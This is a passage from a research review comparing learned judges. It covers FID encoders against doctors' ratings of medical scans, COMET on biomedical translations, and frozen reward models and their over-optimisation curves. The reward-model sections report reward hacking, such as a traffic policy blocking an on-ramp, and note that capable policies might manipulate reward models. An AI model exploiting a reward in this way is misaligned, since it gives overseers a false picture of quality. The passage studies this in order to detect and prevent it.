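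An adaptive encoder can't provide a common measure for comparing generators, however, because it changes in response to each one. Two generators trained this way are scored by different encoders, so their distances can't be compared. Gao and colleagues had to go back to frozen encoders to report their results. That works as long as some encoders stay out of training, since an encoder stops being an independent check once developers start to train on it. Yang and colleagues ran their human study for much the same reason. A low six-encoder average might have meant better pictures, or only that they had found a broader score that a generator could still exploit. In that study, people preferred images from the trained generators to those from the originals in all three model families.

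## Judging medical images and biomedical translations

When a judge does badly because its training data came from elsewhere, training one on material closer to the job does not always help. Medicine is a good place to check this, because scans look nothing like ImageNet photographs, biomedical abstracts read little like news, and specialists have rated both. Several image extractors trained on radiology scans agreed less well with doctors than extractors trained on photographs did. In translation, metrics trained on human ratings lost much of their advantage on biomedical text, though the best of them still came out ahead of everything else.

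### Radiology-trained extractors against medical readers

Because ImageNet contains no medical images, many researchers assumed that FID was meaningless for scans and replaced Inception with their own encoder. Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Performance of StyleGAN2-ADA on Medical Images*, objected that such distances can't be compared with published ones, and that researchers who design the encoder are designing the test for their own generator. They tried ordinary FID on slices from liver CT scans. They trained StyleGAN2 in four ways and asked five people with a medical physics background to tell real slices from generated ones. These people judged 29% of the slices from the generator with the worst FID (10.43) to be real, and 55% of those from the generator with the best (5.06). Across the four generators, the correlation between FID and the share judged real was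 −0.91. That is encouraging, but the four points all come from one architecture, and FID had also seemed most dependable for faces when the generators shared an architecture.

The same group then brought radiology-trained extractors into the comparison. All of these had trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million annotated CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, proceeded as follows:

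1. They trained 16 StyleGAN2 generators, four each on chest X-rays, liver CT, brain MRI and cardiac MRI. Within each group, the generators differed only in the technique, if any, for making a small training set go further.
2. They computed Fréchet distances between real and generated scans with 11 extractors. Four network designs came in two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on RadImageNet. The other three extractors had trained only on ImageNet.
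3. Five readers with medical degrees took one test per generator. Each test mixed ten real images with ten generated ones, and the readers said which were real and rated the realism of each from 1 to 3.

Liver CT gave the clearest result. In the table, the realism gap is the average rating of real slices minus that of generated ones. The distances are relative to the distance between two halves of the real data, and lower is better.

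| Technique | Generated slices taken for real | Realism gap | Inception trained on ImageNet | Inception trained on RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.68 | 1.48 | 3.67 |
| ADA | 24% | 0.52 | 1.24 | 1.89 |
| APA | 10% | 0.82 | 1.37 | 2.22 |
| DiffAugment | 34% | 0.22 | 0.78 | 4.67 |

The readers found DiffAugment's slices the most convincing, and all seven ImageNet extractors ranked that generator first. Three of the four radiology-trained extractors ranked it last, and the fourth ranked it second to last. Unfamiliarity with CT images can't be the reason, since RadImageNet includes about 300,000 of them. The ImageNet extractors also made mistakes. None of them ranked APA last, although it was the readers' least favourite generator.

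On chest X-rays, three radiologists separately ranked the four generators, and all seven ImageNet extractors reproduced their order exactly. The radiology-trained Inception put the generator without augmentation first, although a thoracic radiologist had noticed obviously distorted anatomy in several of its X-rays. This failure is less surprising because RadImageNet, the extractor's training set, has no X-rays. The two kinds of extractor differed less on cardiac MRI, where all of them put the same generator last. The brain MRI results give little evidence either way, since training had become unstable and the readers' realism ratings did not separate generated from real scans for any of the four generators.

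### How much weight the ratings can bear

With ten generated images per test and five readers, each percentage in the table comes from only 50 verdicts. DiffAugment's lead over ADA, 34% against 24%, is 17 verdicts against 12, which could easily be chance. The realism ratings are stronger evidence for DiffAugment, which was the only liver generator whose ratings did not differ detectably from those of real slices (p = 0.717, against 0.001 or less for the other three). So the readers probably preferred it, and the radiology-trained extractors were probably wrong.

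Human judgements of the chest X-rays conflicted. The generator without augmentation tied for first with DiffAugment in the real-or-generated test, at 48%, but came third in the radiologists' ranking. By the real-or-generated test, the radiology-trained Inception's choice of winner would have looked reasonable.

The headline correlation, between SwAV distances and the realism gap over all 16 generators, was 0.475 (p = 0.064). Woodland and colleagues call this significant, but they had set their threshold at 0.05. They also singled SwAV out from 11 extractors, which makes a high correlation easier to find by chance. On natural images, SwAV was one of the extractors that did poorly in the human study by Stein and colleagues. Woodland and colleagues' study is good evidence that training on scans doesn't guarantee a better judge of scans, but much weaker evidence that ImageNet features follow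 doctors' opinions closely.

Woodland and colleagues suggest that radiology training hurts because a network trained to detect disease may concentrate on small regions and neglect the rest of the picture. This explanation is plausible and resembles Inception's attention to hats and seat belts in portraits, but they did not test it.

### Realistic scans with the wrong statistics

The readers judged whether scans looked real. A hospital or a researcher may care more about whether the scans preserve the features a diagnosis depends on, and a generator can succeed at one and fail at the other.

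Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks to learn canonical medical image statistics*, checked this without asking doctors. They trained StyleGAN2 on simulated images, such as mammogram-like textures, ultrasound speckle and slices through virtual breasts. Known mathematical procedures produced these images, so the researchers could work out which statistics a correct generator should reproduce. They chose statistics that experts use to assess realism or that relate to markers of disease. The generator made convincing pictures and learned several basic statistics, but it got several statistics wrong for individual images. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, cite this as a case of good FIDs concealing errors that matter for diagnosis. FID is unlikely to catch such errors because it describes only whole sets of images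 and uses features that nobody chose with diagnosis in mind.

M3-Score, proposed as a complement to FID, uses a frozen encoder called RadioDINO. Like Woodland's unreliable extractors, RadioDINO learned from the images in RadImageNet, but it did so without the labels. It is also a vision transformer, whereas Woodland's extractors were convolutional networks.

Nishankar and colleagues compared encoders by measuring how far each brain MRI slice lay from the average real slice. In pairs of one real slice and one from a diffusion model, the generated slice was farther from the average 82% of the time with RadioDINO's features, 58% with CLIP's and 56% with Inception's, where guessing would give 50%. RadioDINO's advantage was limited to this difficult case. Slices from a weaker generator were easy to detect with any of the three encoders, and CLIP did slightly better than RadioDINO.

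They also tested whether the encoder responds to the parts of a scan that matter most, by adding noise either to a tumour or to healthy tissue of the same shape and size. With RadioDINO, noise in the tumour moved the score 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as noise in healthy tissue, while the ratio for Inception was at most about 1.1. But the noise had to be strong, because below a certain level RadioDINO's distance was zero, and at the lowest level that registered, the confidence interval for its ratio still included 1. When the researchers blanked out the region instead, no metric differed much between tumour and healthy tissue.

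Nishankar and colleagues also put a black square in the middle of every real scan and compared the result with untouched real scans. Measured by FID, this was a far bigger change than replacing real scans with generated ones (213 against 68), but measured by M3-Score it was a smaller one (0.044 against 0.073). They count this as robustness to generic artefacts. M3-Score could just as well be missing a serious defect, because most radiologists would surely prefer a plausible generated scan to a real one with a black square over it.

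The bigger gap is that M3-Score has no ratings from readers. Nishankar and colleagues describe the diffusion model's slices as hard to distinguish from real ones by eye, so RadioDINO evidently detects something that people don't readily see. That could be a medically important error or a harmless trace of how the images were made. The study therefore tests detection on one public dataset, and it doesn't overturn Woodland's finding about agreement with doctors. Nishankar and colleagues seem to accept this, writing that researchers must establish an encoder's suitability for each task and can't infer it from its training domain. They recommend reporting M3-Score alongside FID.

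Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, avoided the question of training data by keeping the Fréchet distance but replacing the learned features with 464 radiomic features, which are hand-written formulas for brightness and texture that radiology researchers have used for years. These formulas have no training domain, although they may still suit some scans better than others. They report that FRD did better than FID at detecting unfamiliar scans and evaluating generated ones, and that it correlated with radiologists' opinions of quality.

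Konz and colleagues also found that a distance based on RadImageNet features improved on the usual metrics in some areas. Their finding and Woodland's seem contradictory but can both be true, because the tasks were different. Much of the work by Konz and colleagues concerns differences between scanners, between types of MRI, or between MRI and CT. Features that help distinguish these groups may not help determine which of four similar generators produces the most realistic images.

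### Why FID stays in use for scans

Most researchers who generate medical images have kept FID anyway, and its practical problems are worse with small medical datasets. In *medigan*, Osuala, Skorupko and colleagues (2022) found that FID values changed with how the images were normalised and with the choice of a radiology-specific extractor. In Nishankar and colleagues' tests, the same generator had an average FID of 67 with 500 images and 170 with 25. That difference is about as large as the one between their good and weak generators with 500 images each.

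One partial remedy is to report reference values. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), which adds signs of disease to healthy scans, uses FID as its only quantitative metric but also reports two reference FIDs. One is between two batches of real scans from the same class, which gives a sense of the natural variation, and the other is between healthy scans and real diseased ones. The method reaches its target if the generated scans are as far from the healthy ones, measured by FID, as real diseased scans are.

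This makes the numbers much easier to read, but equal distance is a weak test of success. Two towns can both be 50 miles from London and still be far from each other. Generated scans could reach the target distance because of blur or odd textures, without showing convincing signs of disease. Measuring their distance from the real diseased scans would be a more direct check, though it would still miss any differences that Inception's features don't capture.

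### Choosing images to train a skin-cancer classifier

Some people generate medical images only to train a classifier on them. The target quality is then how well the classifier does on real patients, and realism matters only if it improves that.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) tested 16 metrics by this standard. They used a diffusion model to make 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion in 16 configurations. These combined four stages of the model's training with four strengths of guidance, a setting that trades variety for closeness to the requested class. They used each metric to select 8,012 images, trained a classifier on each selection, and scored it on real photographs with F2, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed lesions more than false alarms.

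With a Swin-B classifier, images chosen by FID on Inception features led to an average score of 0.511, compared with 0.485 for FID on DINOv2 features and 0.475 for random selection. With a ResNet-50 classifier, Inception's lead over DINOv2 shrank to 0.008, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Stein and colleagues had found DINOv2 much closer to human judgements of realism, so an encoder that is better for one target quality may be no better, or slightly worse, for another.

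Neither encoder was trained to judge skin lesions, so this comparison does not pit a specialised judge against a general one. FID scores whole sets, so each version was used to select one of the 16 configurations, and images were then drawn from that configuration at random. Both selected configurations came from the last stage of training and differed only in guidance, with no extra guidance for Inception's and a little for DINOv2's. The comparison is therefore narrower than the number of images suggests. All the set-based metrics beat random selection from the full pool, but the researchers never tried a randomly chosen single configuration, so sticking to one configuration may account for part of the gain.

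They offer two possible reasons for Inception's lead but tested neither. Images made without extra guidance may be more varied, or Inception may represent images in a similar way to the classifiers, which had also started from ImageNet training.

The averages also hide large differences between lesions. On vascular lesions, FID with Inception raised the score from 0.548 under random selection to 0.680, the best result of any metric. On dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth, it scored 0.137 against 0.156 for random selection, so it offered no measurable benefit. This matters because rare lesions are often the reason for generating images. The configuration ranked best using Inception also produced the images closest to the real training photographs, which is a drawback if those photographs come from patients.

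### How a learned translation metric works

In translation, specialisation usually means training the judge directly on human ratings. Older metrics such as BLEU count the words or word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. This is cheap and needs no training, but it penalises a good translation that happens to use different words. COMET, one of the most widely used learned metrics, tries to predict the rating a person would give:

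1. A pretrained multilingual language model turns the source sentence, the translation and the reference into three lists of numbers of fixed length.
2. A small network takes these lists, and combinations of them, and returns a single score.
3. Training adjusts the system to reduce the squared difference between its scores and human ratings.

For source $s_i$, translation $t_i$, reference $r_i$ and human rating $y_i$, the training loss over $n$ examples is

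$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(s_i,t_i,r_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the metric's score. Training has two stages. COMET first learns from overall ratings of each sentence, known as direct assessments. It then learns from a smaller set of more detailed ratings, called MQM, for which annotators mark each error along with its type and severity. Some versions leave out the reference.

Both kinds of rating come mainly from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs competitions for translation systems and for metrics. Fine-tuned metrics had been winning the metrics competition, and in 2022 its organisers described them as "robust to different domains". But WMT often reuses domains, such as news, so the metrics may have looked robust partly because the test data resembled their training data.

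### The drop on biomedical text

In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 new ratings of biomedical abstracts translated by 21 systems in 11 language directions. Linguists with experience of biomedical text rated the translations using the MQM scheme. The team also commissioned new reference translations, because the original ones were sometimes poor. The abstracts shared less vocabulary with the usual WMT domains than those domains shared with one another. A larger share of the biomedical sentences had no errors (72% against 45% in the WMT domains), but their errors were more often serious.

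The researchers measured how well each metric's scores for single sentences agreed with the human ratings, using Kendall's tau. Averaged over the metrics of each kind, their results were:

| Kind of metric | WMT text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Surface overlap (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| Pretrained model, no training on ratings (BERTScore, two versions of Prism) | 0.184 | 0.245 |
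| Fine-tuned on ratings (five versions of COMET, UniTE, BLEURT) | 0.286 | 0.220 |
| Prompted language model (two versions of GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 |

All seven fine-tuned metrics did worse on the biomedical text, while all three metrics that used a pretrained model without fine-tuning it on ratings did better. The fine-tuned metrics' average lead over surface-overlap metrics fell by almost two thirds, from 0.145 to 0.051. BLEURT fell to 0.100, less than half of BLEU's 0.213.

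Raw correlations can change between datasets because one set of translations is harder to rank, so Zouhar and colleagues compare everything with surface-overlap metrics. They assume that those metrics are equally good in any domain, which is questionable because BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 on the biomedical text while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The fine-tuned metrics' lead almost disappears when measured against BLEU alone but barely shrinks when measured against TER alone. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but its direction is much more certain, because the correlations of metrics that hadn't trained on ratings moved the other way on the same sentences.

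A version of COMET was still the best single metric on the biomedical text, so these results don't mean that a translator of medical texts should go back to BLEU. It scored 0.284, narrowly ahead of the best metric not trained on ratings, at 0.267. This version was trained only on direct assessments. The version also trained on MQM ratings was the best metric on WMT text, at 0.328, but scored only 0.249 on biomedical text. Someone choosing between the two by their WMT results would have picked the worse one for biomedical text.

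The study covers one unfamiliar domain and only single sentences, so it can't show whether the metrics would still have put whole translation systems in the right order. Its metrics also date from 2023 or earlier. The prompted metrics fell even further than the fine-tuned ones, but their developers built them on closed models with undisclosed training data, so nobody outside can say whether unfamiliar text was the cause. (Later sections return to language models as judges.)

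### Why COMET did worse

Zouhar and colleagues went further than the imaging studies and tested several explanations by retraining COMET themselves, for three language directions.

COMET was never as good at judging biomedical text as WMT text, and forgetting during training on WMT ratings isn't the main reason. If it were, COMET's biomedical score should have risen early in training and then fallen sharply. The correlation was 0.071 before any training on ratings and rose to 0.282 after one pass through the direct assessments. It then stayed between 0.270 and 0.282 over up to eight further passes through the MQM ratings. Most of what COMET learned from WMT therefore carried over to biomedical text.

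The researchers also ruled out the possibility that COMET's design is unsuited to biomedical text. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to the training data raised the correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

A third possibility is that the underlying language model doesn't handle biomedical language well enough. To test this, the researchers trained it further on biomedical text, without any ratings. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same language model but no ratings, but it didn't improve COMET. Together, these results point to the ratings COMET learned from as the cause.

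It is still unclear what COMET learns from WMT ratings that fails to carry over to biomedical text, but the different mix of errors may be part of the explanation. Raters classed 44% of the errors in the WMT data as accuracy problems and 47% as fluency problems, compared with 18% and 66% in the biomedical data. A metric that had learned which signs of error usually matter in WMT text could give them the wrong weight in a biomedical abstract, much like the length judge described earlier. The study did not test this explanation.

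### Two ways to be specialised

The judges in the two cases were specialised in different ways. The radiology-trained extractors were trained on the right material, but to recognise what a scan shows rather than whether it looks real. COMET was trained for the right task, predicting human ratings, but the ratings were for text from other fields. Biomedical ratings supply both the right task and the right material, which may be why as few as a thousand of them helped. None of the imaging studies trained a judge on readers' ratings, so it is unknown whether a similarly small number would work for scans. Doctors' ratings would cost more, and a judge trained on one hospital's scans might fail on another's, as COMET did on abstracts.

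Experiments support the claim that narrow ratings caused COMET's drop, but every explanation for the scan results is conjecture. RadioDINO's results hint that the disease labels caused the problem, because it learned from the same images without them. But it also has a different architecture, and Nishankar and colleagues tested it on a different task. Testing this explanation would be fairly easy, because Woodland and colleagues have released their 16 generators and RadioDINO is also public. Someone could score the generators with RadioDINO's features and check whether the ranking comes closer to the readers' ranking.

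## Fixed reward models used to train new policies

Unlike the medical judges, reward models start out suited to their task. Developers train them on human preferences, often using answers from the model they want to improve. But training on the reward model's scores changes the answers of the model being trained, and a developer may later use the same reward model to train a different model. In both cases, the fixed reward model can end up scoring answers very different from those it learned from.

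### How a reward model learns from comparisons

As described earlier, people mark the better of two answers to a prompt $x$, and the reward model $r_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its weights) scores both. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))}}$$

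Training adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_i}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and $\Delta_i$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score in pair $i$.

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the contribution falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the contribution is 2.13, so training changes the model most on the pairs it gets wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. The loss is also computed only on answers that somebody compared, so the score of a very different answer depends on how the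 network extrapolates.

Researchers use the same loss for simulated robots and games, where people compare short clips of behaviour and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. There they usually train the reward model and the policy together:

1. The current policy, which acts at random to begin with, produces clips of behaviour.
2. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares pairs of clips.
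3. The researchers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. The policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats.

Every comparison therefore comes from one policy at some stage of its training. If that policy produces behaviour that the reward model overrates, later comparisons can correct the mistake, but mistakes about behaviour it never produces go uncorrected. The policy can perform well at the end of training while the reward model is still badly wrong about that behaviour, and testing the policy alone won't reveal this.

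### Training a fresh policy on a frozen reward

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem directly in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward model alongside one policy (the *sampler*), froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from random weights (the *relearner*). A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so the researchers could also measure each policy's true performance.

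Their continuous-control task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. They varied the sampler's training from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned the reward ten times and trained five relearners on each result, for a total of 50 relearners per setting. Longer training made the samplers better but the relearners worse, so anyone who judged the reward model by the sampler's performance would have picked the wrong setting.

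The likely reason is that the clips from the sampler trained for 1 million steps covered the range from bad to good running more evenly. With 8 million steps, the sampler soon became competent, so most of its clips showed good running. A new policy starts by flailing, and it needs a reward that can detect small improvements at that stage. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They did not, for example, hold the sampler's training fixed and change only the mix of clips.

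The second task was a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms, joined by a gap two cells wide. True rewards ranged from +10 to −1, and the agent did well by staying in the inside room. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. When the reward model was a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward model was the average of five networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with both kinds of reward model.

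This world is so small that the researchers could inspect the learned reward in every cell. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons involved the outside room, and single networks sometimes gave high rewards there that the comparisons didn't support. If such a reward is higher than any available inside, the best policy for the frozen reward is to go outside and collect it. Five networks are unlikely to make this error in the same place, so averaging their rewards reduces it.

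Longer training is not always harmful. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, the learned reward drifted further from the true one after 400,000 steps, measured by a standard distance between reward functions, but new policies trained on it did no worse. These are all toy problems with simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies that work here may not work at larger scale. I would put more weight on the method than on the remedies, because training a new policy on the frozen reward exposed failures that the usual test had missed.

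### Rewards that rest on accidental cues

A reward model can also be wrong in a way that does little harm. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined reward models trained on examples labelled with the true reward, the easiest possible way to learn it, rather than on comparisons. In one small grid, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward was sensitive mainly to the picture after each move, which suggested that the model instead output 1 when no goal block was visible. The two rules agree on the training data because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

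Tests with hand-made pictures confirmed the guess. With no goal block, the output was close to 1 when it should have been 0. With two blocks, one covered, it was close to 0 when it should have been 1. With many blocks, it was negative.

The researchers then trained policies in a version of the grid that always had two goals. The learned reward gave the wrong values throughout, yet policies trained on it earned almost exactly the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. A policy needs only the correct order of rewards, and the learned reward kept that order. Reaching a goal now earned about 0 and everything else earned slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do.

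This kind of luck depends on the environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that the agent can touch to delete every goal block. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of zero.

They found a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game. The reward model relied mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. (In Breakout the display updates one step late, so the model had to rely on the ball instead.) Removing the display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on that noisier reward still performed somewhat comparably. An accidental cue therefore shows where a reward model could fail, but finding out whether it will fail takes a training run, or at least some thought about what the new environment allows.

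### Repairing a reward and training on it again

More recent evidence on retraining is more encouraging. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from hand-written rewards that were known to go wrong. In a traffic simulator, for example, the reward was the average speed of the cars, and the policy learned to raise it by blocking the on-ramp so that nobody could merge. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the reward put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health.

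Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, and refit the correction. The loss includes two extra terms. One keeps the correction near zero wherever the written reward already agrees with the preferences. The other favours fixing a wrong ranking by lowering the reward for the behaviour people rejected, rather than raising it for the behaviour they chose.

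They then repeated McKinney's test by training new policies from fresh random seeds on the repaired rewards. In the traffic, diabetes and pandemic-lockdown simulators, the new policies were close to optimal. When training ran longer than it had during the repair process, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the diabetes task.

This experiment used three seeds per task and simulated preferences, so it can't establish how often repaired rewards still work when used to train new policies. They would plausibly be more robust than rewards learned from scratch, because the hand-written part still gives sensible values to behaviour that nobody compared, and the reference policy adds clips that the trained policy would not have produced. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training any new policy for the same number of steps as during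 the repair. This is sound advice, but it means the amount of training is part of the reward's domain, so a developer who freezes the reward and trains a new policy for more steps is using it outside that domain.

### The over-optimisation curve

How much optimisation can a fixed reward model take? Measuring this with people would require an enormous number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model:

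1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgement.
2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one to which it gave the higher score.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs.
4. They optimised a language model's answers against each small reward model, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and had the gold model score the results.

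They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the answers had moved from the starting policy, as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N, this depends only on the number of candidates. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The coefficient $a$ is the initial rate at which true reward rises, and $b$ determines how quickly the gains turn into losses. True reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$. The researchers chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

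Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. These are invented values, but they show the shape:

| Candidates (N) | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, 16 candidates already achieve 90% of the possible gain, and drawing 1,000 loses only 5% of it. Extra candidates do fairly little harm in best-of-N because distance grows so slowly with N. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since every update moves the policy again. Its curve has a different form, $R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$, with its own coefficients. It also covers much more distance for the same gain, so a safe KL value for one method can't be used to choose one for the other.

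The decline in true reward matters for a frozen judge because ordinary noise can't produce it. If a score is quality plus independent, bell-shaped error, as in the earlier best-of-N example, the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mostly to answers falling outside the reward model's training distribution. They did not test this explanation separately, but it agrees with the earlier length results and with what happened to image generators trained on FID.

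Several of their other results bear on how to choose and use a reward model:

- Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and the change with size was smooth enough to predict the peak in advance.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not help, while four times as much data did.
- A larger policy (6 billion parameters against 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at nearly the same distance.
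- A penalty for straying from the starting policy worked like stopping early. It did not give a better true reward at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings.

They also calculated how much replacing the reward model during training should help. If developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points, the final true reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. The gain comes entirely from the $b$ term, which they attribute to leaving the training distribution. The shortfall from ordinary noise remains. The calculation assumes that every round has the same coefficients and that distances add up, but they didn't check either assumption.

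The main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model, so its errors may resemble those of the models it was supposed to test. Any output that all of them overrated would have counted as good, so the true curve for human judgement may well be worse. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expected that this could change with more capable systems, and warned against extrapolating their curves to such systems.

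### What later work has changed

Some methods train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Its error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so excess length is a common symptom but probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

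Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, then the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

In this argument, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. Allowing a divergence of $K$ is about as useful as picking the best of $e^K$ draws, which lies about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the average. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. The gain from optimisation therefore can't exceed the gain from picking the best of those answers, and it stops growing once $K$ reaches about $\log M$.

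The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$), and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the general conclusion that returns to data diminish very quickly. If the formula is exactly right, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40% and double the safe divergence.

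Aouad and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers from the starting policy instead of training a new one. Their theory caps the gain but does not predict a later fall. Real training runs can level off with or without a later fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the training reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers while the true reward hovered around zero. Answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit. The true reward did not fall, but anyone watching the training reward would have believed that the model was improving steadily.

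Other researchers have tried to update the reward model as the policy changes, or to predict problems before training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, and proposes adapting the reward model to the policy's internal states as they change. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) keeps the reward model fixed within a run, but forecasts which behaviours would change, and by how much, if it were edited. It bases the forecast on the difference between the old and edited versions' scores on samples from the current policy. Such forecasts would be useful for repairs like those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, which currently need a full training run to evaluate.

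### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Most developers can't afford to train a policy on every candidate reward model, so they compare the models on a benchmark. RewardBench was the first popular one, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a replacement benchmark with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that real users typed to a chatbot, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. The prompts cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most categories, the reward model must score one correct answer higher than three wrong ones.

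Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the first version of the benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the format, because random guessing now scores 25% instead of 50%. A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the best of four only about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. So the drop can't measure how much unfamiliar prompts hurt accuracy. The best model scored 84.1 overall, with 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. Scores on the two versions also agreed less closely for outside developers' reward models than for the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

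For best-of-N, the new benchmark predicts results well. The researchers used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available language model, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. They then used each of 113 reward models to select among the answers. The correlation between benchmark score and average result was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger ones produced too many correct answers for the selection to matter much. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models people use now.

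It predicts much less about the results of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same starting model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard method, and averaged each trained model's scores over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1.

| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result in best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
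| Same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

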